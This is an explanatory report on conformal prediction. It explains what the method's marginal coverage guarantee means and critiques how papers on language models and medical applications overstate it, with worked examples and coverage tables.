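# How conformal prediction guarantees are overstated for language models and in medicine

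## What does a conformal guarantee say?

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that replaces a model's single answer with a set of answers, sized so that the set contains the correct one in a chosen share of cases, say 90%. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their collaborators developed it from the late 1990s onwards. It can be applied to any predictive model, including linear regressions, neural networks for medical images and large language models, and the user does not need to know how the model works or how accurate it is. The user does need cases that were not used to train the model and whose correct answers are known.

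Interest in conformal prediction has grown with the spread of models that are hard to analyse directly. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) recommends the method for high-risk settings such as medical diagnostics. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) applies it to the free text of language models, to make an answer correct with a probability that the user picks. "Guarantee" is a fair word because the method rests on a true theorem, but the theorem is about an average, so what it guarantees depends heavily on what goes into that average.

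### Split conformal prediction, step by step

Most applications use split conformal prediction, which trains the model on one set of data and sets the error rate with another. Suppose a hospital has a trained classifier that, given a chest X-ray, assigns a probability to each of several diagnoses. The model stays fixed from here on, and the hospital proceeds as follows.

1. It chooses a score, a number that is high when an answer fits the case badly. A common choice is one minus the probability that the model assigns to the answer, so that a diagnosis with probability 0.95 scores 0.05 and one with probability 0.10 scores 0.90.
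2. It collects a calibration set: n X-rays from outside the training data, each with its correct diagnosis. For each of them it computes the score of that correct diagnosis.
3. It sorts the n scores and takes the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest as its threshold. Here α is the error rate that the hospital will tolerate, 1 − α is the nominal level, and the half-brackets mean rounding up.
4. For every new X-ray it returns all diagnoses that score at or below the threshold. This is the prediction set.

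If n = 19 and α = 0.1, then (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th smallest of the 19 scores. If that score is 0.85, the set includes every diagnosis to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.15. When the model gives a new X-ray 0.55 for pneumonia, 0.25 for heart failure and less than 0.15 for each other diagnosis, the set contains pneumonia and heart failure. An X-ray with 0.97 for a single diagnosis gets a set of one, and an unclear image for which six diagnoses share the probability equally gets a set of all six.

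Why should this come out at 90%? The new X-ray has a correct diagnosis too, and that diagnosis has a score, although nobody at the hospital can compute it yet. Put it together with the 19 calibration scores and there are 20. If the new case is of a kind with the others, nothing singles out its place in the ranking: its score is equally likely to be the smallest, the second smallest, and so on up to the largest. The prediction set misses the correct diagnosis only when the score ranks 19th or 20th. That leaves 18 ranks out of 20, or 90%. (The argument assumes that no two scores are tied. Ties can only push coverage, the share of cases in which the set contains the correct answer, upwards.)

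The formula uses n + 1 because the new case is ranked along with the n calibration cases. With 20 calibration cases and a 90% target, the new score has 21 possible ranks, so the formula takes the ⌈0.9 × 21⌉ = ⌈18.9⌉ = 19th smallest calibration score, which gives coverage of 19/21, or 90.5%. Taking the 18th smallest, because 18 is 90% of 20, would give only 18/21, or 85.7%. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) proves that without ties the coverage is exactly ⌈(1−α)(n+1)⌉/(n+1), so it exceeds the nominal level by at most 1/(n+1).

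### What the probability ranges over

In general form the theorem reads

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α,

where X is the new case, Y its correct answer and C(X) the prediction set. Nearly everything that can go wrong in reading this line goes wrong at the letter P. The probability covers the draw of all n + 1 cases, the calibration set as well as the new case, as Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, point out right after writing the formula down.

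The guarantee describes what happens when the same procedure is repeated many times. Each time, somebody draws 20 new X-rays, computes a threshold from 19 of them, and checks whether the prediction set for the last one contains the correct diagnosis. In the long run, it does so at least 90% of the time. Statisticians call this probability marginal, meaning averaged, and the guarantee applies only to this average.

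A hospital calibrates once and keeps the same threshold for months, rather than drawing new calibration X-rays for each prediction. The 19 X-rays it drew may have been unusually easy. In that case the threshold is too low, and the system's long-run coverage, called its calibration-conditional coverage, is below 90%. This is consistent with the theorem, which only guarantees coverage of at least 90% on average over calibration draws.

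The average over new cases can also hide large differences between groups. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population in which 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group B, with prediction sets that always contain the right answer for A and never for B. Coverage is 90%, so the guarantee holds. A patient from group B would want 90% coverage for people like her, or better still for people with her exact features, but Angelopoulos and Bates note that no method can guarantee coverage for every set of features in full generality.

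A 90% conformal guarantee does not justify a physician in telling a patient that her set contains the right diagnosis with 90% probability. The physician always knows something more about the patient, such as her age, her history and what the image looks like, and the theorem does not give the probability once any of this is taken into account. 90% would be a reasonable betting rate if we knew only that the patient came from the same population as the calibration cases, and nobody had yet looked at the calibration scores.

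### What the theorem needs, and what it does not

The step "equally likely to take any rank" rests on one assumption, exchangeability. A sequence of cases is exchangeable if every reordering has the same joint probability distribution. Independent draws from one fixed distribution are exchangeable. Cases dealt from a shuffled finite archive are also exchangeable, even though each X-ray removed changes what remains and the cases are therefore not independent. Exchangeability is thus a weaker condition than the independence usually assumed in textbook statistics.

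Exchangeability is still a real condition, and it must hold for the calibration cases and the new case together. A hospital can't tell from its calibration set alone whether next month's patients will resemble it. A new scanner or a different mix of referrals may break exchangeability, and any such difference is called distribution shift. After a shift, the new score may land in the top ranks far more often than two times in twenty, and the formula doesn't give the new rate.

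A further requirement is easier to overlook: the hospital has to fix the score before it touches the calibration set. If the model has trained on the calibration X-rays, it will tend to fit them better than it fits new ones. The calibration scores then come out too low, and so does the threshold. Subtler versions of the mistake exist. In one of the textbook's exercises a user has two finished models, picks the one with the lower error on the calibration set, and calibrates it on the same cases. Angelopoulos and colleagues ask their students to explain why the guarantee has lapsed. (The choice itself has made the calibration scores look better than new scores will.)

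Conformal prediction became famous because its theorem does not require a particular shape of data distribution, a good model, or a large sample. These are strengths, but they come with trade-offs.

Any model can reach its target coverage if its prediction sets are large enough. Suppose a model's scores are random noise. Calibration then finds a high threshold, and with ten possible diagnoses, the prediction set will contain about nine of them, picked at random. Coverage is 90%, but the set is worthless. The guarantee also holds when the calibration set has only eight cases. At α = 0.1, the threshold should be the ⌈8.1⌉ = 9th smallest score, but there are only eight, so by convention the threshold is infinite and every set contains every possible diagnosis. Whether the sets are useful depends on the model and the score, so a report of coverage is incomplete without set size.

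### Risk control and the second parameter

A prediction set either contains the correct answer or misses it, which is too crude a measure for many tasks. Risk control replaces the yes-or-no miss with a loss, such as the fraction of a tumour's pixels that a segmentation model leaves out, and bounds the average loss. In conformal risk control, the version by Angelopoulos and colleagues, the user again tunes one threshold on a calibration set. With 19 cases, α = 0.1 and a loss between 0 and 1, the rule picks the least cautious threshold at which the 19 losses add up to no more than 1. If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit, this allows one miss, so the threshold is again the 18th smallest score. The loss must never increase as the threshold becomes more cautious, or the bound can fail badly. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) relaxes this condition by using the stability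 of the calibration procedure instead. The bound on the average loss is still marginal and still assumes exchangeability and a fixed model, and the same is true of the recent refinement in *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026). Other forms of risk control, such as Learn Then Test, bound the loss of the particular system that the user has calibrated. This requires a second parameter, δ, the allowed probability of a bad calibration draw. With δ = 0.05, at least 95% of calibrations yield a system whose long-run average loss stays within the limit. Up to 5% may yield one that exceeds it, without any sign to its owner.

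### Sampling until the set should contain an acceptable answer

The recipe for X-rays assumes a short list of possible diagnoses that a computer can go through one by one. A language model has no such list because its possible outputs are all strings of text. Many different strings may also be acceptable answers to the same prompt.

Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, get around this by calibrating the sampling process. Their program draws an answer from the language model and adds it to the set unless its estimated quality is too low or it is too similar to an answer already there. The program then computes a confidence score for the whole set, and repeats these steps until the score is high enough or it has drawn a fixed maximum number of samples (20 in their experiments). Quality, similarity and confidence each have a threshold, and calibration means finding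 a combination of the three that works.

In a toy case from the paper, every sample has the same known probability p of being acceptable, independently of the others, so one can compute how many to draw. With p = 0.3 and a tolerated failure rate of 10%, seven samples are enough. In practice, p is unknown and varies from prompt to prompt, so Quach and colleagues use Learn Then Test. For each combination of thresholds, they count the calibration prompts for which the set contains no acceptable answer. They keep the combination only if a statistical test, corrected for the number of combinations tested, rejects the hypothesis that its true failure rate exceeds the tolerance ε. If no combination passes, the method abstains or falls back on a trivial solution.

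The result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration draw, the system's sets contain an acceptable answer for at least a share 1 − ε of new prompts. This is stronger than the marginal guarantee and requires more data. For a single combination with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, 19 calibration prompts without a failure would not be enough, because a system that fails on 10% of prompts has no failures in 19 with probability 0.9¹⁹, or about 13.5%. It takes 29 prompts without a failure to bring this probability below 5%. The proof also assumes independent draws from one distribution, which is a stronger assumption than exchangeability.

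A guarantee that the set "contains an acceptable answer" is of modest use to someone reading the output. In one of the paper's tasks, drafting radiology reports from chest X-rays, the set may hold several reports, and the guarantee does not identify which one is acceptable. Quach and colleagues therefore add a filter that selects individual sentences, calibrated so that in a chosen share of cases, all the selected sentences are correct.

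### Deleting claims until the rest should be correct

Mohri and Hashimoto's method, conformal factuality, returns one answer instead of several. It splits a language model's answer into separate claims and gives each a confidence score, where higher is better, unlike the X-ray score. It then deletes the claims that score below a threshold and merges the rest into a text. The answer counts as correct if a reference, such as an encyclopedia or whatever a human checker can find, supports every remaining claim.

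Each output can be treated as a prediction set containing all the more specific statements that imply it. For example, "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" stands for a set that includes "Lincoln was born at Sinking Spring Farm in Hodgenville, Kentucky". The output is correct if the true answer is in this set. Deleting claims from a text makes it vaguer, which enlarges its set, much as adding diagnoses enlarges a list.

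Calibration needs one number per answer, in place of the score of the correct diagnosis. For each calibration answer it is the lowest threshold at which everything left is correct and stays correct at all higher thresholds. The paper illustrates deletion with a sentence on Abraham Lincoln that makes three claims: where he was born (it has Idaho, which is false), what office he held, and what he was best known for. Assume that the other two are true, and give the claims some invented scores, with thresholds moving in steps of 0.01:

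| Claim | Score | True? |
|---|---|---|
| He was the 16th president | 0.90 | yes |
| What he was best known for | 0.60 | yes |
| He was born in Idaho | 0.30 | no |

At a threshold of 0.30, the answer still includes the false Idaho claim. At 0.31 and every higher threshold, that claim is removed and all the remaining claims are true, so the number for this answer is 0.31. If the Idaho claim had scored 0.70, the number would have been 0.71, and that threshold would have removed a true claim too.

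The rest of the procedure is the same as before. With 19 calibration answers and α = 0.1, it sorts the 19 numbers and takes the 18th smallest. Suppose this is 0.55. The filter then removes every claim that scores below 0.55 from each new answer. If the Lincoln sentence in the table were a new answer, the filter would remove the false Idaho claim and keep two true claims. In the variant where Idaho scores 0.70, the false claim would reach the user along with the true ones. The rank argument limits such failures to 10% of answers on average. This average is again marginal, taken over the calibration answers and the new one together, and the guarantee has no δ.

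An answer counts as "correct" here if every claim left after filtering is true, so one false claim makes even a long answer a failure. Mohri and Hashimoto also describe a looser variant, in which a chosen fraction of the remaining claims has to be true. The proof requires that an empty answer count as correct, since otherwise there might be no safe threshold at all, and Mohri and Hashimoto concede that the calibrated threshold may be high enough to leave answers uninformative or empty. In their test on short biographies by GPT-4, when the target was for 80% of answers to contain no false claim, most answers lost around half of their claims. Some of the deleted claims will have been true, and a medical answer still counts as correct under this definition if the filter has removed a true warning about a drug.

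## How do papers and products word the guarantee?

The hospital of the previous section has 19 calibration X-rays and a 90% target, and sooner or later someone there must describe the system to people who have not read the theorem. The description can stay close to the mathematics or drift a long way from it:

- "Over repeated draws of calibration X-rays and a new X-ray from the same population, the prediction set contains the correct diagnosis at least 90% of the time." This is the theorem.
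- "The prediction sets contain the correct diagnosis with 90% probability." The repeated draws and the shared population have dropped out.
- "This patient's set contains her diagnosis with 90% certainty." An average has become a promise about one person.
- "Clinicians can trust the system." The number has gone too, and with it any way of checking the claim.

Research papers contain wordings close to all of these, sometimes several in the same paper. Four papers illustrate this, including two discussed earlier. Mohri and Hashimoto delete a language model's doubtful claims, and Quach and colleagues sample answers until the set should hold an acceptable one. Wang, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *ConU*, also build sets of sampled answers, but for models that return only text, without their internal probabilities. Lenhof, Eckhart and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable anti-cancer drug sensitivity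 prediction and prioritization*, predict which drugs will work against a given cancer cell line, a population of tumour cells grown in the laboratory.

These four examples were selected, so they don't show how common each wording is. Measuring that would require counting the wordings in a defined sample of papers, product pages and press releases. All four are academic papers and none describes a commercial product, although two come with software whose wording also matters.

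### The full statement

Quach and colleagues give the most complete statement of the four. Having assumed independent draws from one distribution, they write down their guarantee with its two parameters, the tolerated failure rate ε and the allowed probability δ of a bad calibration draw. In slightly simplified notation it is

P( P(the set contains an acceptable answer | calibration data) ≥ 1 − ε ) ≥ 1 − δ,

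and they explain that the inner probability covers the new prompt and the outer one the calibration data. One paragraph earlier, Quach and colleagues describe the same sets as ones that "provably contain at least one acceptable response with high probability". The shorter sentence isn't false. It does merge two probabilities into one, and the shared distribution has disappeared from it.

The other three papers also include the theorem's conditions. Mohri and Hashimoto prove their result for exchangeable cases and explain in the introduction that conformal sets contain a correct output "on average". Lenhof and colleagues name both exchangeability and the marginal coverage property when they describe their method, and Wang and colleagues list two assumptions before their proof. A reader could work out an accurate claim from the full text of any of the four papers, but not from the abstract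 alone.

### Titles and abstracts without the conditions

The table sets a phrase from each abstract beside a qualification from the body, limitations section or appendix of the same paper.

| Paper | In the abstract | Elsewhere in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Mohri and Hashimoto | "80-90% correctness guarantees" | The rate is an average over inputs and calibration draws, and a drastic change of inputs can void it |
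| Quach and colleagues | "distribution-free guarantees" | Prompts must be independent draws from one distribution, which excludes multi-turn dialogue |
| Wang and colleagues | "strict control over the correctness coverage rate" | At least one of the sampled answers must be correct, and users have no way yet of verifying this |
| Lenhof and colleagues | "guaranteeing user-specified certainty levels" | At a nominal 90%, coverage was about 73% for the drug-sensitive cell lines under one scoring rule |

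Mohri and Hashimoto put the word "guarantees" in their title and follow their conclusion with a frank limitations section. They write that if the calibration set mixes several tasks or users, correctness for any one of them may differ significantly from the target. Coverage may also deviate if the calibration set is small and the same threshold is reused repeatedly, and the guarantee may not hold at all if the inputs change drastically. They mention none of these limitations in the abstract, where they advertise that the method needs "very few human-annotated samples".

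The limitation about small calibration sets weakens that selling point. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled 50 answers per dataset and, in their main test, calibrated on half of them. With 25 calibration answers and an 80% target, the threshold is the 21st smallest of the 25 numbers. If at least 21 of them fall in the lowest 70% of the distribution, the system's long-run rate of correct answers will be below 70%. For independent answers without ties, about 9% of calibrations would fall more than ten points short of the advertised rate in this way, and the system's owner would have no reason to suspect it.

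The user chooses the level of the guarantee, but the abstract also makes "80-90%" look like something the experiments measured. The theorem supplies any level up to 1 − 1/(n+1), which is about 96% with 25 calibration answers, however poor the scores. The experiments measure how much text has to be deleted to reach the chosen level. The abstract slightly overstates how much is left when it says that the method keeps "the majority" of the original output, since the short biographies lost about half of their claims. About three quarters of the claims survived on Natural Questions, a collection of queries that people typed into Google, and about 90% survived on mathematics problems. In both of those cases, the share of wholly correct answers rose by some 15 points, from around 75%.

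The abstract by Quach and colleagues uses the technical term "distribution-free", which means that the proof assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution. A hospital manager could easily misread it as meaning that the result holds however the distribution changes. In an appendix on their assumptions, Quach and colleagues exclude distribution shift, and also multi-turn dialogue, because successive prompts depend on each other. The proof therefore doesn't cover follow-up questions to a chatbot. The abstract also presents the method as applicable to any language model interface that allows sampling. The procedure can run on any such interface, including a chatbot, but the guarantee applies only where the assumptions in the appendix hold.

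Wang and colleagues call the guarantee "strict". They tested seven language models on four sets of questions, two of them medical, at a nominal level of 90%, and report coverage of 90.19% to 100% across the 28 combinations. "Strict" fits these results, but the theorem promises less, since it allows coverage to fall below 90% when the calibration draw is unlucky.

The program samples ten candidate answers for each question, and Wang and colleagues' proof assumes that at least one of them is correct. They require the same of every calibration question, which they can check against reference answers, but new questions have no reference answers. If the ten candidates contained no correct answer for, say, 20% of new questions, and the sets reached 90% coverage on the rest, they would contain the correct answer only 72% of the time. On MedQA, a set of medical examination questions, the first-choice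 answers of one of the models tested (LLaMA-2-7B-Chat) were right 38% of the time, so it would be surprising if ten samples always included a correct answer. Wang and colleagues begin their limitations section by acknowledging that they still need a criterion to verify whether the correct answer is among the samples. In the same section, they leave non-exchangeable data to future work but do not mention that coverage is an average.

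Lenhof and colleagues use a random forest, a large collection of decision trees that vote, to predict from a cell line's gene activity whether a drug will work against it ("sensitive") or not ("resistant"). In their abstract, they refer to "user-specified certainty levels" without mentioning that coverage can differ between these two groups. At a setting of 90%, the sets contained the true class about 90% of the time, averaged over drugs. But under the scoring rule that gave the most single-class answers, coverage was about 73% for sensitive lines, which are the ones that matter for choosing a treatment. Sensitive lines are the minority for most drugs in the main analysis, so higher coverage of the resistant lines kept the average near 90%.

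Lenhof and colleagues report this plainly and try two remedies. The first calibrates each class separately, which should give 90% coverage for both. Coverage for sensitive lines reached only 85%, which they suggest is because such lines are scarce. The second met the target for both classes, mostly by returning "sensitive or resistant". That answer is always correct, so the "certainty" was real, but it doesn't show whether a line is sensitive.

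The papers all use the word "rigorous". Wang and colleagues write that conformal prediction turns "any heuristic uncertainty notion into rigorous prediction sets", and Lenhof and colleagues call it a "mathematical rigorous certainty estimation framework". Quach and colleagues don't use the word in their abstract, but they offer a "rigorous coverage guarantee" in the introduction. The proof is rigorous, but it concerns the threshold, and the underlying score is still heuristic. Wang and colleagues score an answer by how many of the sampled answers share its meaning and how similar it is to the others, weighting the two equally. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but calibration only finds a cut-off for it and does not convert any one answer's score into a probability that the answer is right.

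### An average turned into a promise about one answer

Applying an average guarantee to a single case makes a claim wrong, or at least unsupported, whereas leaving out a condition makes it vague. A small change in wording can be enough. Lenhof and colleagues list among their contributions "guarantees for the correctness of a prediction for a previously unseen sample". They add "under specific conditions" and point to the section that explains them, so the sentence is not careless. But a sample is one cell line, and the theorem does not guarantee the prediction for any individual cell line. They also use "certainty" as another name for coverage, which makes this mistake easy. Coverage is a frequency over many cases, whereas "certainty" normally describes how sure someone is about a particular case.

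The difference matters once somebody acts on the sets. Lenhof and colleagues write that a single-class set indicates that one can be confident in the model's prediction, and they build a ranked list of drugs for each cell line from the sets that contain only "sensitive". Suppose a system produces 100 sets. Fifty contain both classes, so they always include the correct one. The other fifty contain one class each, and ten of these are wrong. Coverage is 90%, as promised, but only because the two-class sets raise the average. A user who relies on the single-class sets gets a wrong answer 20% of the time.

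In the drug lists that Lenhof and colleagues produced, the median share of listed drugs that were effective was 92% under one scoring rule and 83% under the rule that calibrates each class separately. The conformal step helped, since the same model without it reached 76%. The drawback was that the lists included the most effective drug for only 75% and 56% of cell lines respectively. A reader would learn more from these useful results than from the word "guaranteeing". But the 83% came from a system set to 90%, and the theorem doesn't bound the share of listed drugs that are effective, so it neither explains the shortfall nor provides a way to fix it.

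Wang and colleagues use the most sweeping wording, writing in their introduction that their prediction sets "always encompass the correct answers" at various error rates. "Always" cannot be literally true, since an error rate of 10% allows a miss in one case out of ten. In their MedQA results, they look only at non-empty sets, find coverage close to 100%, and conclude that in high-stakes situations without reference answers "we can ensure" that the small set contains the correct answer. Ignoring empty sets is legitimate in itself, since users can see that a set is empty and take it as a signal to ask an expert. But "ensure" is far too strong for a frequency observed on one collection of exam questions, especially since the proof assumes that a correct answer is among the candidates.

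The same experiments show that an individual user may gain little even from perfect coverage. For LLaMA-2-7B-Chat on MedQA, Wang and colleagues report 100% coverage, with an average of 4.28 answers per set. When they picked the answer with the lowest uncertainty score from each set, accuracy was 40.8%, compared with 37.9% for the model's original answers, so a student or doctor who needed one answer would still have got a wrong one more than half the time.

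Mohri and Hashimoto are more careful in their prose. They concede at the outset that guarantees on every output may be impossible, and define their goal as correctness with a chosen probability over some distribution. In a figure caption, they shorten this to the claim that coverage "guarantees the correctness of the associated output". The wording is shorter still in their prompts for the language model that merges the claims left after filtering into readable text. They wrote one prompt for each kind of task. The one for biographies introduces the claims as "a set of facts that are true", and the one for mathematics uses the same phrase with "steps" instead of "facts".

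As an instruction to a model, this is harmless and probably practical, since it discourages the model from adding its own doubts or corrections, but it is false for some inputs. At an 80% target, up to one answer in five may still contain a false claim, which the prompt presents as true. The output doesn't mention this error rate. One biography in the paper is reduced to two sentences, which state without qualification that Zamfir Ralli-Arbore, born in 1848, was a Romanian political activist from Bessarabia and that he died in 1933. In another example, the filter removed so much that the output expressed uncertainty and recommended a search engine, which at least alerted the reader. Anyone who builds a product on such a method has to decide whether to state the error rate with each answer, and how to word it.

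### Coverage turned into trust

The loosest wordings refer to trust, reliability or safety instead of probability. Wang and colleagues end their abstract with "trustworthy guarantees for practical open-ended NLG applications" (NLG, or natural language generation, is the production of text by a model). Their evidence is that the prediction sets are small. Small sets are more convenient than large ones, but whether anyone should trust them depends on whether the application resembles the calibration questions, and the four question collections cannot show whether it does.

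Mohri and Hashimoto bring safety in more cautiously. They write in their introduction that safe deployment in fields such as health, law or robotics "requires outputs to be correct with at least some known, user-specified probability". Read literally, this makes a known error rate one requirement among possible others. Since the next paragraph offers a method to meet it, a reader may well conclude that the method makes deployment safe. By the limitations section, however, the probability is "known" only for inputs like those in the calibration set, and may differ from one user to the next. (Whether guaranteed coverage would amount to safety even if every assumption held is a larger question, which a later section takes up.)

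Quach and colleagues state the claim and its limits closest together. In an appendix on limitations, after the bibliography, they write that uncertainty estimates have important implications for the safety and reliability of deployed models. In the next sentence they turn to what can go wrong. The method assumes independent data from one distribution and needs a suitable test of what counts as acceptable, and its sets may be too large or take too many resources to obtain. They also stress that the guarantees are probabilistic and need not hold for a particular type of input. A radiologist who wanted to know whether the method would work for her paediatric X-rays would need to read this appendix.

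Lenhof and colleagues put "reliable" in the title of their drug-sensitivity paper and define reliability as the level of trust that one can have in a prediction for a new case once the model is in use. They write that "certainty guarantees" can provide such trust, and they developed their conformal software to meet the demand for this trust in healthcare. In their discussion, they call the software a potentially valuable asset for medical decision support. By their definition, reliability concerns the individual case and the time after deployment, and the marginal guarantee covers neither without further assumptions.

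Lenhof and colleagues took all their cell lines from Genomics of Drug Sensitivity in Cancer, a public database of laboratory experiments. In the main test of their method, they divided the cell lines at random into training, calibration and test cases, which makes exchangeability a reasonable assumption. A patient's tumour isn't drawn from that database. It sits among healthy tissue, and the patient may be taking several drugs at once, while each measurement in the database records the effect of a single drug on cultured cells. Lenhof and colleagues acknowledge that more complex laboratory models may represent tumours more accurately and that data on drug combinations would make their tool more valuable for medical decisions. They also plan to extend the software so that it delivers "certainty guarantees under various distribution shifts". Until such an extension has been built and tested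 on patients, the 90% in their paper applies only to cell lines from one database.

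## What does average coverage over many random splits show?

Researchers usually support a claim about coverage with what this report calls random-split evaluation. They shuffle a dataset with known correct answers, compute the threshold from one part, and count how often the prediction sets for the other part contain the correct answer. Many repeat this with 50 or 100 new shuffles and report the average. At a nominal level of 90%, the average is 90% or slightly above, and they present this as evidence that the guarantee holds in practice. This is weaker evidence than readers are likely to think, because the average would be close to 90% for almost any model on almost any data.

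### Why the average comes out right

When the new case comes from the same archive as the calibration cases, the rank argument reduces to counting. An archive of 20 X-rays with 20 different scores can be split in 20 ways, each holding out one X-ray and calibrating on the other 19. The prediction set misses only when the held-out X-ray has one of the two highest scores. Average coverage over all 20 splits is therefore 18/20, or 90%, which can be calculated before seeing any of the images.

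Larger archives work the same way. Without ties, mean coverage over all possible splits is k/(n+1), where k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ is the rank of the threshold, so it lies between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n+1). The theorem requires exchangeable cases, and shuffling makes them exchangeable because every case has the same chance of landing in a given part. This holds wherever the archive came from, as long as the score was fixed before the split.

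A poor model passes this test as easily as a good one, but with larger sets. A language model that saw the benchmark during training also passes. Its scores for the correct answers are too low in both the calibration and test data, so the threshold is too low as well. The experiment then shows 90% coverage with small sets, but neither the coverage nor the set size may carry over to questions the model has not seen. Wrong labels do not lower the average coverage either, because the experiment measures agreement with the archive's labels, whether or not they are correct.

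The "strict control" that Wang and colleagues claim for ConU also rests on random splits. They calibrated on one eleventh of each question collection and tested on the rest, and average coverage stayed above 90% when they varied this ratio. But none of their 28 results fell below 90%, which is more than one would expect from the theorem. When no scores are tied, coverage from a single calibration can be above or below the target, and the average over many splits is almost equal to it.

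Tied scores and the choice of questions could each have raised coverage. Wang and colleagues' method requires dropping calibration questions for which no sampled answer was correct. If they also dropped such questions from the test set, the calibration and test questions would still be exchangeable, but the reported coverage would describe only the questions that remained.

### What the test can catch

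Random-split evaluation is still useful as a test of the software. If a programmer uses n instead of n + 1 when computing the threshold, average coverage can fall several percentage points below the target when the calibration set is small. The test will often also reveal a sign error in the score or a difference in how the program prepares the calibration and test data.

Average coverage over many random splits can also expose choices that a researcher made after looking at the calibration data. Suppose a researcher has five scores that are all pure noise, calibrates each on the same 50 cases, and keeps the one with the lowest threshold because it gives the smallest sets. Each score alone has mean coverage of 90.2%, but the one she keeps has about 85%, because choosing the lowest threshold favors one that is low by chance.

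The experiment shows this only if she selects the score again within every split. If she selects it once on the whole archive before shuffling, the score doesn't depend on the split, and the average coverage returns to 90%. If a method was tuned on a benchmark beforehand, reporting its average coverage over 100 random splits of the same benchmark doesn't test whether the tuning harmed coverage.

### The spread behind the average

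A user gets a single threshold with its own calibration-conditional coverage, rather than the average over 100 splits. When cases are independent and scores are continuous, an exact formula describes how this coverage varies from one calibration draw to the next.

The derivation replaces each score with its position in the population, so that 0.7 means 70% of cases score no higher. These positions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the model or the original scores. The threshold's position is the system's long-run coverage, and it is the k-th smallest of n independent draws from this even spread. Long-run coverage therefore follows the Beta(k, n+1−k) distribution, a bell-like curve between 0 and 1 that narrows as n grows.

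With ten calibration cases and α = 0.1, the formula gives k = ⌈9.9⌉ = 10, so the threshold is the highest of the ten scores. Coverage falls below 85% only if all ten scores fall in the lowest 85% of the population's scores, which has probability 0.85¹⁰, or about 19.7%. The table gives the same calculation for larger calibration sets at a nominal level of 90%.

| Calibration cases | Threshold | Mean coverage | Standard deviation | Chance of coverage below 85% |
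|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | highest score | 90.9% | 8.3 points | 19.7% |
| 50 | 46th smallest | 90.2% | 4.1 points | 11.2% |
| 200 | 181st smallest | 90.0% | 2.1 points | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 901st smallest | 90.0% | 0.9 points | under 0.01% |

In a paper, the column of means would look like four successes, because the means don't reveal the enormous differences in the other columns. More calibration data also doesn't make a system more likely to reach 90%. The chance of ending up below the target is about 35% with ten cases, 43% with 50 and 48% with 1,000, although the shortfall gets smaller.

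Few readers would work out the spread in coverage for themselves, so it helps when a paper reports it. In *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers*, Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu (2026) drew 50 random calibration sets for each of 11 collections of everyday and specialised images. They counted the runs in which coverage reached at least 89.5%, half a point below the 90% target. Split conformal prediction averaged 90.7% coverage, which alone would have seemed to confirm the guarantee, but only 77.1% of the runs reached 89.5%. They note that a user who asks for 90% coverage may get closer to 85% when the calibration set is small.

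Part of the spread in such experiments arises because a finite test set gives only an estimate of the system's long-run coverage. Measured coverage therefore varies more than the Beta formula implies, following what is called a beta-binomial distribution. This extra noise matters when judging whether measured coverage of 89% or 94% is a failure.

### A clinic calibrates once

Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, use this spread to criticise how medical papers use the theorem. The average in the theorem would describe a clinic's experience only if the clinic repeatedly recalibrated on fresh cases, but a clinic calibrates once or rarely. The guarantee is often promoted as holding for calibration sets of any size, which sounds ideal in medicine because labelled cases are scarce. Kladny and colleagues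 worry that clinicians who hear this will settle for calibration sets that are far too small.

Kladny and colleagues trained a model to sort microscope images of colon tissue into nine types, two of them associated with colorectal cancer. They used 10,000 images for training and divided the rest into a calibration pool and a test set. From the pool they formed many separate calibration sets of 10, 50 and 200 images, and measured the coverage each one gave at a nominal level of 90%. Mean coverage was above 90%, as the theorem requires. But 19% of the ten-image sets gave coverage below 85%, and this shortfall disappeared only at 200 images.

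The 19% is close to the 19.7% in the table, as expected, because this experiment also uses random splits. A worse model, or images of something else, would have given about the same figure. Kladny and colleagues therefore didn't discover anything about histology, and their result is as predetermined as the averages they criticise. Their objection applies beyond histology, to any split conformal system calibrated once on a small sample.

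Averaging over calibrations is the right way to check a theorem about an average, and Kladny and colleagues accept that the theorem is valid. The average is also the relevant number for some people, such as a vendor that sells software to 500 hospitals, each of which calibrates it on ten of its own cases. Coverage averaged over the hospitals will be about 91%, provided that each hospital's future patients resemble its calibration cases. But nearly 100 of those hospitals will be running a system with coverage below 85% without knowing it. The objection is therefore right about individual hospitals, but it doesn't refute the vendor's claim about average coverage.

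Kladny and colleagues also exempt several related methods, including Learn Then Test, the form of risk control that Quach and colleagues use for language models. These methods have a second parameter, δ, so their guarantees already apply to someone who calibrates only once.

Ordinary split conformal prediction can offer something similar if the user picks a higher rank for the threshold. Suppose a hospital has 50 calibration cases and wants coverage of at least 90% in at least 95% of calibrations. It can use the 49th smallest score as its threshold instead of the 46th. The chance that coverage falls below 90% is then 3.4%, but mean coverage rises to 96%, so the prediction sets will be larger. With ten cases, no rank is high enough, since even using the highest score gives coverage below 90% in about 35% of calibrations.

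Kladny and colleagues discuss a guarantee of this sort, which comes from the same binomial calculation, and judge it practically meaningful only for very large calibration sets. Whether the set must be very large depends on how much of a shortfall in coverage is acceptable. With α = 0.1, being 95% sure of at least 85% coverage takes about 110 independent cases, which many hospitals could label. Being equally sure of at least 89% takes roughly 2,500. For a rare disease, even 110 cases may be impossible to collect, and then the objection fully applies.

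### A guarantee of 95% and a measurement of 94.2%

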